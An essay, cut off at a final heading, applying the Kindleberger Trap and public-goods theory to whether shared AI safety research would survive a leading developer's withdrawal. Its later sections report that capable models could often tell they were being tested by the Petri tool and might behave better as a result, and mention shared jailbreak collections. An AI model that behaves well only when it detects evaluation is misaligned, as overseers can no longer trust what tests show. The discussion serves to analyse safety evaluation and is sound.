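# The Kindleberger Trap and the funding of shared AI safety research: what happens if a leading developer withdraws

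## What the Kindleberger Trap is and how it might apply to AI developers

In international relations, the Kindleberger Trap is a failure in which a leading power stops supplying the public goods that an international system relies on and no other power takes over. The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term in 2017. He named it after Charles Kindleberger (1910–2003), an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had explained the Great Depression of the 1930s in much the same way.

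A similar worry applies to artificial intelligence. The companies with the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, pay for some safety work that people outside the company can use. They publish research on how to make models behave as intended, release tools for testing models, and help write open standards. They also sometimes let outsiders test a model more deeply than ordinary customers can. A company can stop most of this whenever it likes. If one of these developers did, the others might fill the gap, shared safety work might shrink a bit, or it might collapse as the world economy did after 1929. Anyone who expects a collapse is relying on something like Kindleberger's reasoning, which has several steps that could each be wrong.

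### What Kindleberger thought went wrong in the 1930s

In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), Kindleberger asked why the Great Depression went so much deeper and lasted so much longer than other slumps. He argued that the world economy does not steady itself. Some country has to steady it, partly at its own cost, and between the wars no country did. *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, by Eichengreen and DeLong, quotes his summary that "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." Britain had played this role through the nineteenth century and up to 1913, but after the First World War it no longer had the resources. The United States had them but did not accept the role.

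The 1973 book gave the stabiliser three functions. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, went back over the period, and his details show what happened when nobody performed them:

- Keeping a relatively open market for distress goods, meaning goods that producers have to sell at whatever price they can get. After the 1929 crash, New York banks cut off credit for imported commodities, and the prices of coffee, copper, rubber and several others fell by 10 to 25 percent. Exporting countries badly needed somewhere to sell. In June 1930 the United States raised its tariffs instead, and more than forty countries retaliated.
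- Counter-cyclical long-term lending, meaning loans abroad that grow when business is bad. American lending was erratic. The stock-market boom that began in 1928 pushed up interest rates and cut off foreign loans, which squeezed Germany, Australia and Argentina. New foreign bond issues recovered to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, but Kindleberger thought the recovery feverish, and confidence did not come back with it.
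- Discounting in a crisis, which means lending cash against sound assets that nobody will buy during a panic. This is the job of a lender of last resort. In May 1931 bank failures began to spread from Austria. The Bank for International Settlements, then brand new, tried to organise rescue loans but was too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe, and the United States and France did not yet see the problem as theirs.

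By the revised edition of 1986, Kindleberger had expanded the list to five. He added keeping currencies stable and coordinating countries' economic policies, and Kwan's 2025 article, *Watch Out for the Kindleberger Trap*, includes both.

The lack of a crisis lender is probably the most useful part of the story for thinking about AI, because it let a local problem become a general one. Vienna was a fairly minor financial centre, but the panic spread from there to Berlin, and then to London and New York. Eichengreen and DeLong explain that some of it spread through direct links, since German banks held deposits in Vienna and London merchant banks had lent to Germany. The rest spread through fear, because once a big Viennese bank had failed, investors could not tell which other banks were hiding the same trouble. Speed also mattered. Kindleberger wrote that a last-resort lender may have to act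 within hours, and a committee of governments rarely can.

Kindleberger based this argument on history. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) describes him as an economist with little patience for elaborate models, who had lived through the Depression and helped design the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after 1945. Looking back over two centuries, he saw a stable period under Britain before 1914, another under the United States after 1945, and an unstable, leaderless one in between. Political scientists turned this observation into hegemonic stability theory, the theory that an open and stable international economy needs one dominant state to maintain it. That is a big claim to base on three periods, and scholars argued over it for the next two decades.

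### Nye's trap needs two failures

Nye wrote *The Kindleberger Trap* in January 2017, shortly before Donald Trump first took office, as advice on American policy toward China. Commentators were already worrying about the "Thucydides Trap", the danger that an established power comes to fear a rising one so much that they go to war. Nye (2017) told Trump to worry also about a China "too weak rather than too strong", which would enjoy the international order without contributing to it.

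Nye didn't claim that this was already happening. He called China's record mixed. China was by then the second-largest funder of United Nations peacekeeping, and its new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank followed international rules, but it had rejected an international ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

The trap therefore occurs only if the old leader stops providing public goods and its successor fails to start. The withdrawal of a single country or company is not enough. In 1947, for example, public goods continued to be provided because the United States replaced Britain. Nye's *American Leadership and the Future of the Liberal International Order* recounts that Britain had become too weak to go on supporting Greece and Turkey, and the United States took its place. The following year, the United States was paying for the Marshall Plan.

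In 1973, Kindleberger saw six possible futures, which Eichengreen and DeLong list. In the three good ones, the United States recovered its leadership, Europe took over, or countries gave real authority to international institutions. In the three bad ones, the United States and Europe fought over the lead, each vetoed the other's plans, or one was unable to lead while the other was unwilling, which is the only one of the six that repeats the 1930s.

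In Kindleberger's account, Britain lacked the means to lead and the United States lacked the will. Kwan describes the reverse in Trump's second term, with the United States cutting back by choice and China, whose economy was about 64 percent the size of America's in 2024, not yet strong enough to replace it. A developer that withdrew from shared safety work while it could still afford to pay would look more like Kwan's United States than Kindleberger's Britain. That is mildly reassuring, since a leader that stopped by choice can change its mind.

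### Why a very large member pays when others do not

Underneath both accounts lies an economic argument about who pays for things that everyone can use.

A public good is something one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is impractical to exclude those who don't contribute. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Economists call using such a good without contributing to it free riding, and it is often the sensible choice. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that one member's contribution may add a fair amount to the total, but that member's own share of the increase can be tiny. Each member may therefore have a reason to hold back, even if they would all much prefer everyone contributing to nobody contributing,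 and if they all hold back, the good isn't provided.

The economist Mancur Olson described an important exception in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Sometimes one member of a group gains so much from the good that it is better off paying the whole bill than going without, even if it resents the free riders. Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group. If the good costs C and member i gains V_i from it, the group is privileged when V_i > C for at least one member, regardless of what the others pay.

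Suppose there are ten AI companies and a testing tool that costs $10 million to build. The largest company would gain $15 million from having the tool, and each of the other nine would gain $2 million. The largest company would build it and come out $5 million ahead, and the others would benefit without paying anything. Without the largest company, the other nine would together gain $18 million from the tool, so as a group they would still benefit from building it. But none of them would spend $10 million to gain $2 million, so the tool wouldn't be built unless several agreed to split the cost.

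Kindleberger's account of the world economy describes the same problem, with countries in place of companies. Webb and Krasner (1989) explain in *Hegemonic stability theory* that small and medium-sized countries know their own contributions barely affect whether a public good is provided, so they look after themselves and hope that others will contribute. A world made up only of such countries gets too little stability. A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the rest that it can supply the system's public goods largely alone. It also has a motive to do so because, in Nye's words, the largest powers "can see the effect and feel the benefit of their contributions".

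The large member buys only as much of the good as suits itself, ignoring what more would be worth to the others. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) models this behavior in military alliances and compares the model with data from NATO and the United Nations. It concludes that members will devote too few resources to the common purpose, and that the larger ones will pay more than their proportional share. A privileged group can therefore easily have too little of the good. If there seems to be too little shared safety work today, that isn't evidence that a leader has withdrawn.

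Under Olson's inequality, quitting makes a leader worse off as long as V_i is greater than C. If a leader does quit, the cost must have risen, its own gain must have shrunk, or it must have run out of money, as Britain did. An AI company's gain could shrink if its published safety research started helping rivals win customers. Anyone who predicts disaster after a withdrawal should explain why the leader withdrew, because the cause affects whether anyone else would want to step in. A higher cost would also deter possible successors, but a change of mind by one company's board would not.

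Economists have already used an idea about firms to explain states, which makes it more plausible to apply this theory to AI companies. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, defined a hegemon by analogy with a dominant firm, as a country whose market power significantly exceeds that of every rival. However, firms differ from states in ways that could still invalidate the comparison.

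### The argument about AI, in five premises

Other writers have already applied some of these ideas to AI. In a blog post, the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods to "friendly AI", roughly AI that is safe and does what people want. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies will invest too little in safety because each bears the cost of its own safety measures, cannot capture all of the benefit, and can benefit from what the others do. They also apply Olson's idea of a privileged group, but to states, arguing that a great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and benefit everyone else in doing so. *Kindleberger Trap*, a short online entry in the You On AI Field Guide, uses Nye's term for the difficulty of governing AI one country at a time.

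None of these is an argument about a company's funding, and no published paper seems to use Kindleberger's name to argue that shared safety work would collapse if one developer stopped supporting it. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe for the 1930s to be a good guide to a developer's withdrawal. Withdrawal here means a developer's decision to stop providing money, staff time, tools or model access for shared safety work.

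1. Shared safety work is a public good. The term covers safety research, evaluation tools (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and open standards, so long as people outside the organisation that pays for them can use them.
2. One developer is its dominant supplier, with a share so large that the others could not quickly replace it.
3. If that developer leaves, nobody replaces it.
4. Supply then collapses and does not merely decline.
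5. The collapse destabilises the whole field.

The public-good premise explains why other users of safety work aren't already paying for it and might not start. It doesn't establish how much any one company supplies, so the argument also depends on there being a dominant supplier. If five developers each paid for a fifth of the total, four-fifths would remain after one left, even if everyone else kept free riding.

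The premise that nobody replaces the leader corresponds to America's failure to take over from Britain in the 1930s. Free riding makes this outcome plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since America did take over in 1947. A rival developer, a government or a foundation could pay for the research, several smaller companies could pool their money, or the original developer could come back. These options roughly match Kindleberger's three good futures for the world economy, which were a leader that recovers, a new leader and a common institution.

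The fourth premise depends on a distinction between decline and collapse. Supply has declined if it is lower but people can still use it, and it has collapsed if it is too small to be usable and nobody restores it in the time its users need. Suppose a developer stops funding a widely used set of tests for dangerous capabilities. If academics and smaller companies keep the tests running but add new ones slowly, the supply has declined. If nobody updates the tests as new models arrive, and the scores no longer help anyone judge those models, the supply has collapsed. The definition of collapse includes a time limit for the same reason that Kindleberger's lender had to act in hours. An official who has to make a decision about a model next month can't use a replacement that arrives two years later.

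Decline would also be bad, but more contributions can repair it, even if they come late. To guard against collapse, somebody must be ready to take over before the leader withdraws.

Public goods theory alone doesn't predict a collapse. Olson and Zeckhauser derived under-supply, which can be mild or severe. Kindleberger's crisis lending also had a threshold, since a rescue loan too small to convince frightened depositors may do little more good than no loan. Anyone who holds the fourth premise needs a reason to think that shared safety work has a similar threshold. It might be more like a public library, which gets worse when it loses half its budget but still lends books.

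The last premise requires channels like the ones that carried the panic from Vienna to Berlin, and some are easy to imagine. Developers and governments that had relied on the same tests would lose a common way of comparing models. Each developer might fall back on private tests that outsiders can't check, and then one company's accident could cast doubt on all the others, much as one failed bank made investors suspect the rest. These are guesses about how the field might respond, whereas the deposits that German banks held in Vienna are documented. Without such links, a collapse would hurt only the people who used the tools.

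## Whether the theory holds for states

Hegemonic stability theory has fared poorly among scholars who study states. Cohen recounts that it faded into obscurity after two decades of debate. Robert Keohane, the political scientist who named the theory in 1980, disagreed with it. In its crudest form, the theory holds that a hegemon is both necessary and sufficient for a stable world economy, which neither the historical record nor the economics supports. But a company's withdrawal would be worrying even if the theory were right only that a group that has relied on one large supplier will struggle to replace it. Several of the standard objections to the crude version do not refute this weaker claim.

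### Kindleberger's later case for a leader

Kindleberger spent much of the 1980s restating his argument in more general terms. In a 1981 article on dominance and leadership, he worried less about a country with too much power than about a world of free riders, all waiting for somebody else to take charge. He preferred the word "leadership" to "hegemony", which he disliked for its overtones of force. *A Simple Analytic of a Selfish Hegemon* (Hamada, 1995) describes his idea of leadership as paternalistic, with the leader as the member who has the responsibilities.

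*International Public Good without International Government* (Kindleberger, 1986) addresses free riding among countries. A national government can deal with free riders by taxing them, but no government can tax other countries, so international public goods depend on some country choosing to pay more than its share. Agreed rules and habits of cooperation might sustain the system for a while, but Kindleberger expected them to lose momentum quickly unless somebody stayed strongly committed. Two years later, he called the United States a "faltering leader with no heir apparent". West Germany and Japan had followed it faithfully for most of four decades and showed little wish to take over.

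The argument is strongest for emergencies. Countries do most of their coordinating in calm periods, when delay does little harm. From 1961 the main central banks had a network for lending each other currency in a crisis, which Kindleberger thought ideal for the purpose. But it needed the central banks with strong currencies to lead, and it weakened whenever one of them seemed to hold back. During Mexico's debt crisis in August 1982, the Federal Reserve made $1 billion available as a bridge while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to arrange longer loans. Kindleberger found this sort of improvisation "less than reassuring".

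### Leaders who pay and leaders who collect

Kindleberger's leader bears the cost of supplying the good, but a country strong enough to do that may also be strong enough to make others pay. In 1985, the political scientist Duncan Snidal distinguished benevolent leaders, which supply the good and let smaller states ride free, from coercive leaders, which act more like governments. A coercive leader also supplies the good but makes the other states contribute, possibly more than the good is worth to them.

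It can be hard to tell which kind of leader a state is. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Europe $11.6 billion in Marshall Plan grants. Eichengreen notes that traditional historians see the grants as benevolence with some geopolitical benefit to the United States, while revisionists stress the concessions Washington got in return, including trade terms for Germany and IMF oversight of exchange rates.

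Eichengreen also uses a simple game to show why a very large country might prefer paying to punishing. Two countries have fixed exchange rates, and either can devalue its currency to win sales worth g from the other. But each devaluation causes monetary instability costing c in total, which the two countries bear in proportion to their size. The smaller country, with a share s of the world economy, gains from devaluing if g > sc. The larger country gains from retaliating only if g > (1 − s)c.

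If g is 3 and c is 10, two countries of equal size would each bear a cost of 5 to gain 3, so neither devalues. If one country is only a fifth of the total, it bears a cost of 2 and comes out 1 ahead by devaluing. The large country then loses 11. It could win back 3 by devaluing as well, but that would cost it another 8, so it does nothing. It would have done better to pay the small country a little over 1 not to devalue.

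In this model, a leader is itself unlikely to wreck the system but is rather bad at disciplining others. Eichengreen allows that the result could change in a longer game, where a large country might build a reputation for retaliating.

When a benevolent leader leaves, the group loses what that leader paid. If the leader was coercive, the group may also lose some of what the other members paid, because nobody is making them pay any more. But members that were paying more than the good was worth to them would be glad to see that leader go.

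### Britain had help

The theory's early evidence came largely from the gold standard, the pre-1914 system in which countries fixed the value of their currencies in gold. London was the centre of that system, and Eichengreen cites an estimate that sterling bills settled 60 percent of world trade. But a stabiliser ought to lend in a crisis, and Kindleberger himself had noticed that in 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank of England would have been the "borrower of last resort", with Paris as the lender.

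The stability also did not reach everyone. When the Bank of England raised interest rates to attract money, central banks on the Continent raised theirs too, and the money came out of Latin America and other poorer regions. Eichengreen concludes that if there was a hegemon, it was the European centre as a whole.

He thinks Britain contributed mainly by being a focal point. Other central banks already agreed on what monetary policy was for, and having one obvious bank to follow made it easier for them to coordinate. Being that bank costs much less than making a rescue loan. A successor wouldn't need to be rich, but the others would have to agree on whom to follow.

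Some of Eichengreen's evidence favours the theory. He finds that American power mattered a great deal in the first years after 1945. He also thinks the absence of a leader between the wars contributed to a damaging scramble for gold, in which France's share of the world's monetary gold rose from 13 percent in 1928 to 28 percent in 1932. He is less sure that a lender of last resort would have prevented the crisis of 1931. Britain borrowed $650 million from New York and Paris with little delay and still had to leave the gold standard. If the pound was weak for deeper reasons than panic, a bigger loan would only have delayed its exit.

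The evidence from trade is similarly mixed. Cohen reports that when Stephen Krasner compared hegemony with the openness of world trade from 1820 to the 1970s, his theory explained three of the six periods.

This record shows that a leader isn't enough on its own, since even Britain and the United States at their strongest needed partners. It is much weaker evidence about whether those partners could have managed alone, because French help for London doesn't show that France could have run the system without London.

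### Whether the goods were public

John Conybeare objected in 1984 that free trade, the theory's standard example, isn't a public good. A country can exclude some trading partners by putting tariffs on them and not on others. A large country can also profit from tariffs, because it buys so much that cutting its purchases pushes down the price foreigners charge. On this view, a selfish hegemon would have reasons to close its markets.

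Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* lists the theory's public-goods assumption as one of three that critics had attacked, along with its assumptions about free trade and privileged groups. Much of the dispute came from treating public and private goods alike, and Hamada tries to reconcile the two sides by separating them. Small countries exploit the large one by free riding on public goods, while the large country can use its market power to exploit the small ones when the goods are private, such as traded products.

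Conybeare's objection therefore seems right about trade but does not refute the theory. A central bank can refuse to lend to a particular country, but it can't stop that country from benefiting when a loan elsewhere ends a panic. His point also suggests that goods are more likely to survive a leader's exit if suppliers can exclude those who don't pay, because the remaining members can then form a club and charge for entry, as countries do with regional trade agreements.

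### Whether a few members could take over

Olson's logic does not require a single country to pay for the good. Snidal argued that after a hegemon's decline, a few of the larger states could supply it together, and that hegemonic stability was only a special case of cooperation. He used the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a k-group, the smallest set of members who would gain from supplying the good even if they alone paid for it.

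In the earlier example of the $10 million testing tool, suppose the largest company withdraws, leaving nine that would each gain $2 million from the tool. If five of them split the cost, each would pay $2 million and gain nothing on balance. If six split it, each would pay about $1.67 million and come out about $330,000 ahead, even if the other three paid nothing. So k is 6. In general, if every member gains V and the good costs C, k is the smallest whole number for which kV > C.

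Six companies could sustain such a deal by making each contribution conditional on the others. If one pulled out, the other five would no longer gain from paying, so they would stop too, and the company that quit would lose its $330,000 gain. Getting six companies to sign is harder. Each would rather be one of the three that pay nothing and gain the full $2 million, so they might wait a long time for others to volunteer. If the tool were worth $6 million to each company, k would be 2, and two companies could reach a deal quickly.

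States have shared the work of supporting a common system. Eichengreen points out that when fixed exchange rates came under threat in the 1960s, the Group of Ten leading financial powers mounted the rescues together. Even then, the payments could be lopsided. Between the British devaluation of 1967 and March 1968, several governments jointly sold $3 billion of gold to defend its official price, and the United States supplied $2.2 billion of it.

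Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation could survive a hegemon's decline, but called his defence of this claim ill-founded and offered another model. Hamada is more pessimistic and expects supply to become increasingly deficient as the leader's relative weight falls, because a smaller leader receives a smaller share of the benefit.

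Snidal's k-groups are also less reassuring about a sudden withdrawal than about a slow decline. Snidal was writing about decline, in which other states grow and the old leader remains a member that can still pay its part. When a leader withdraws, the group loses its contribution, and the other states are no larger than before.

### Whether institutions outlast their founders

Keohane's objection is that a hegemon may be needed to set up an institution, but other states then have good reason to maintain it. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), he argued that states want shared rules and organisations because these make agreements easier to reach. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he added that they are harder to build than to maintain. They also let members see who is keeping their promises.

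This also supports the k-group argument. Suppose the testing tool already exists and costs $3 million a year to run, and each company gains $2 million a year from using it. Two companies are then enough to keep it running, although it took six to build it.

Kindleberger titled his 1986 review of Keohane's book *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation*, and the word "inertial" suggests his doubts. In 1988 he still hoped that the habits formed under American leadership would last, but he wouldn't predict that they would.

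The IMF and the world trade rules carried on after 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. For a long time this seemed to support Keohane, but it was a poor test because the United States was still the hegemon. Cohen reports that the American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to under a quarter by the mid-1970s, but that most of the downward trends had levelled off by the end of the 1980s. Keohane later conceded that a book with his title should have been about the distant future. DeLong goes further, arguing in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony* that America's ability to lead was rising when Keohane wrote.

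The first Trump administration revived the question, partly by halting funding for the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2020. *International Institutions, Institutional Balancing, and Peaceful Order Transition* (2020) argued that worry about a Kindleberger Trap was unwarranted because great powers compete through institutions and reform them, which helps keep the institutions alive. The United States put that argument to a harder test in 2025.

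### Global health since 2025

The United States had long been the largest funder of health programmes in poorer countries. In January 2025 the second Trump administration froze most foreign aid and gave a year's notice that it would leave the WHO. By March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced the cancellation of 83 percent of the programmes at USAID, the American foreign aid agency.

*Financing Global Health 2025*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, estimated that international health aid fell 21 percent, from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $39.1 billion in 2025. American health aid fell by more than $9 billion, or about two-thirds. The 2025 figures are estimates published in July of that year, before final accounts were available.

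Other donors, taken together, replaced none of it. The same report estimated that Britain cut its health aid by about $800 million, France by about $550 million and Germany by about $300 million. These governments, the likeliest successors, had budget troubles of their own when the leader left, and Britain said openly that it was moving money from aid to defence. Free riding is probably not the main reason for the cuts, since a free rider has no need to reduce what it already gives.

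The WHO did better, but it still cut its planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In May 2025 its members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 percent, and China promised $500 million over five years. China's pledge comes to $200 million per two-year budget, less than a sixth of the roughly $1.3 billion that the United States gave in 2022–23.

Some services stopped or shrank at once. When the WHO surveyed 108 of its country offices in March and April 2025, 70 percent reported disruption to health services, though this was a quick survey of officials and did not count patients. A waiver let American-funded HIV treatment continue, but it limited preventive HIV drugs to pregnant and breastfeeding women. The administration also ended the Demographic and Health Surveys, from which many poorer countries got their basic figures on births and child deaths. This made the effects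 of the other cuts harder to measure. The Gates Foundation later paid to finish some surveys already under way.

The best-known death tolls from the USAID cuts are projections from models, not counts of people who have died. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet*, estimated how USAID spending had affected death rates in the past and used this to project about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range from 8.5 million to 19.7 million. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, projected 4 million additional AIDS deaths by 2029 if the services that America supported collapsed. Both figures would fall if governments or other donors restored the money.

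This is fairly good evidence that nobody may replace a large funder within a year. It is weaker evidence about public goods, because much health aid buys things like pills, which only one patient can take. The surveys and the WHO's disease monitoring are closer to public goods. Keohane's side can point out that the WHO survived, but an organisation can keep its members and rules while doing much less, and its survival does little to help people who relied on the work it dropped.

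### When a leader's exit does harm

David Lake, whose 1993 review largely ended the academic debate, warned against rejecting the theory outright. Part of the theory still holds, as a set of conditions under which losing a leader is dangerous.

A leader's withdrawal is more dangerous when the good needs fresh money or work every year. Rules that everybody already follows can last a long time on habit, and if the leader was mainly a focal point, the others can agree on a new one. But household surveys and clinics need continued funding. The danger is greater still if users can't be charged, or if the leader had also been making other members contribute.

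Who remains matters just as much. A gap is easier to fill when two or three of the remaining members each gain a lot from the good than when twenty each gain a little. Those members must also be able to pay when the leader withdraws. Europe's donors were rich enough in 2025, but they were cutting their own budgets, and the pressures that lead a leader to cut funding may well affect its likely successors too.

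Kindleberger also worried that committees would take too long to act in a crisis. Advance notice helps only if somebody is ready to use it. In 1947, Britain gave Washington about six weeks' warning before it stopped supporting Greece and Turkey, and President Truman asked Congress for the money within three weeks. The United States could pay the whole bill and wanted to. The WHO had a year's warning of the US withdrawal, but its members still had to cut the budget by a fifth.

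## Which parts of shared safety work are public goods

The cuts to global health aid hit both HIV drugs and household surveys, but only the surveys were much like a public good. Shared safety work is a similar mix. The first premise treats all of it as a public good, so each item has to be both non-rival (one party's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can practicably shut out those who don't pay).

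*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) uses the standard division of goods into four kinds, according to which of the two tests they pass. Food and cars fail both tests and are private goods. A streaming service is a club good, because one subscriber doesn't use up the film but the company can lock out anyone who hasn't paid. Fish stocks are a common-pool good, because it is hard to keep boats away and every catch leaves fewer fish. Street lighting and knowledge pass both tests and are public goods.

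### Findings, tools and standards

Published safety findings are public goods because any number of people can use them without leaving less for others, and the researchers can't stop rivals from using them once they are published. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety research also tends to have high upfront costs and large spillovers, meaning benefits to people who didn't pay for it. Its authors strongly suspect that too little exploratory safety research gets done as a result.

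Until a company publishes a finding, though, it can keep others from using it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, drew partly on conversations with current and former staff and concluded that the leading developers keep some safety research to themselves. It cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The post says that mundane reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most of the unpublished work. Still, a developer could withdraw from shared safety work just by ceasing to publish, even if it continued all its research.

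Open-source evaluation tools are also public goods. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free toolbox in which one AI model acts out a situation with the model under test and another scores the conversation for problems such as deception. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The software is free, but someone has to pay for the computing time to run it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) put each model through 181 scenarios twice and had three other models score every conversation, for a total of 1,086 scorings per model.

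An open standard is even less rivalrous, since a common format for reporting test results becomes more useful as more developers adopt it. Tassey (1999) wrote in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* that standards have "considerable public good content". Not every standard is open, however. Kindleberger himself wrote a 1983 article titled "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods", which is included in the anthology *The Economics of Standards*.

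### Benchmarks with secret questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. If the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. Many benchmark makers therefore keep questions private. MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, has 12,000 practice prompts for its English safety benchmark and another 12,000 private ones for the official test.

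Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes them excludable, and the sponsor may decide who sees them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI and owns them. Epoch AI can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but a safety benchmark could easily have the same terms.

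To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the secret questions there, and the developer may keep a copy. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school exams, where candidates take away only what they remember. Each test may therefore make the benchmark slightly less reliable for the next user, which is a mild form of rivalry.

Google DeepMind is trying to remove this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that previously either outside testers had to give the developer their questions, or the developer had to give them the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the pilot, a small Gemini model takes confidential tests inside a sealed computing environment that hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the testers. This would reduce how much the questions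 lose their value through use, but they would remain excludable.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, call a frontier benchmark a public good. That seems right for the scores, which anyone can read once the tester publishes them, but not for the questions. They themselves advise protecting the live questions while publishing how the benchmark works, who wrote it and how its owners check for leaks. In their model, publishing the questions makes the scores less informative, while publishing the procedure makes them more informative. Truong and colleagues recommend much the same approach.

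A producer that can exclude people from using its benchmark can capture more of the benchmark's value. Esposito and Zhang show that a producer spends too little when it captures only part of that value. Suppose spending I million dollars a year on a benchmark creates 20√I million dollars of total value. More spending is worthwhile until another dollar adds only a dollar of value, which happens at I = 100. A producer that captures 30 percent of the value stops at I = 9, because beyond that point it gets back less than a dollar for each extra dollar it spends.

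A producer that can charge for official tests may capture more of the value of its work than one that gives its questions away. But if its customers are the developers whose models it tests, it also has a reason to please them.

### Members-only reports, money and model access

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities (*FMF Information Sharing*). The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. This shared information is a club good, because one member can use it without leaving less for the others, and outsiders can't see it.

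In the Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, "incident reporting" typically means a one-way report from a company to an authority after something has gone wrong. A report that only the authority can read is also excludable.

Excluding people from a non-rival good is normally wasteful, since their use leaves no less for others, but someone who reads about jailbreaks may be an attacker. The Forum considers some of its planned tools too sensitive to publish, though it intends to try sharing information with other frontier developers. Exclusion also discourages free riding if a member that stops contributing loses access to everyone else's reports. Regional trade agreements discourage free riding through exclusion too.

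Grant money and computing credits are private goods, even when the recipient uses them to produce a public one. They are rivalrous because a dollar that pays one researcher can't pay another, and excludable because the funder chooses who gets them. Blomquist and colleagues describe research funding, computing power and specialised staff as both rivalrous and excludable.

Model access is excludable because the model's owner can refuse it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the top language models as closed to everyone except their developers. Access is also slightly rival, since each outside team takes up staff time and computing capacity. One foundation's money can replace another's, but no foundation can grant access to a developer's unreleased model. If the developer refuses, outsiders can get access only if someone persuades it or a government compels it.

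| Item | Does use leave less for others? | Can its owner shut people out? | Kind of good | What remains if the sponsor stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | No | No | Public | The finding |
| Open-source evaluation tool | No | No | Public | The last version, without upkeep |
| Secret benchmark questions | Slightly, since each test risks a leak | Yes | Mostly club | Old questions, if the owner still allows their use |
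| Published benchmark scores | No | No | Public | Scores for older models |
| Open standard | No | No | Public | The text, and the habit of following it |
| Members-only reports | No | Yes | Club | Old reports, and new ones from other members |
| Grant money | Yes | Yes | Private | Whatever the recipients haven't spent |
| Computing credits | Yes | Yes | Private | Usually nothing after they expire |
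| Model access | Slightly | Yes | Mostly club | What testers have already learned |

Most of what shared safety work produces is therefore a public good, but most of what goes into it is not. A developer that withdraws takes back its inputs but can't take back findings and tools that are already public, so the damage depends heavily on how long those stay useful.

### What lasts after the sponsor stops

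Economists distinguish a stock, which is what has built up so far, from a flow, which is what is added each year. The published literature on AI safety is a stock, while new research and test questions, software maintenance and this year's grants are flows. If a sponsor withdraws, its contributions to those flows stop.

Stocks lose value at different rates. A mathematical proof can last indefinitely, and a good method may outlive many models. A measurement of how one model behaves is of little practical use after the developer has replaced the model. Benchmarks probably age fastest, and Esposito and Zhang give a simple equation for it:

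B(next year) = (1 − δ) × B(this year) + A

Here B is how well the benchmark's scores reveal real differences between models, δ is the share of B lost each year, and A is what new work adds. If δ is 40 percent and the sponsor's exit reduces A to zero, B falls to 60 percent of its starting value after one year, 36 percent after two and about 22 percent after three. In their model δ also increases as AI improves, so the real decline could be steeper.

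The loss happens because a question is most informative when its difficulty is near the limit of the best models' ability. If all models get it right or all get it wrong, it can't separate them. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which AI systems passed the human score within eighteen months.

They also expect replacement questions to become steadily more expensive, because harder questions need rarer experts. Their evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts for AI work. The premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for people doing the easiest quarter. This shows that difficult expert work costs more today, but it is only indirect evidence about future benchmarks. If AI systems learn to write and check good questions, replacing old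 ones could get cheaper.

A released tool can quickly need more work. Three months after launching Petri, Anthropic added 70 scenarios and rewrote many of the old ones, because capable models could often tell they were being tested and might behave better as a result. Together, the rewriting and a filter for unrealistic details cut the rate at which Anthropic's Claude models showed this awareness by a median of 47 percent. Anthropic also had to keep the software working as developers changed the interfaces to their models. In May 2026, the company released a third version and handed further development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

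If Petri were abandoned, it would still be free to everyone and might still run. But a model that recognised the old scenarios could look safer than it was, and a tester who trusted the result might be worse off than one with no tool.

### Three ways that contributions combine

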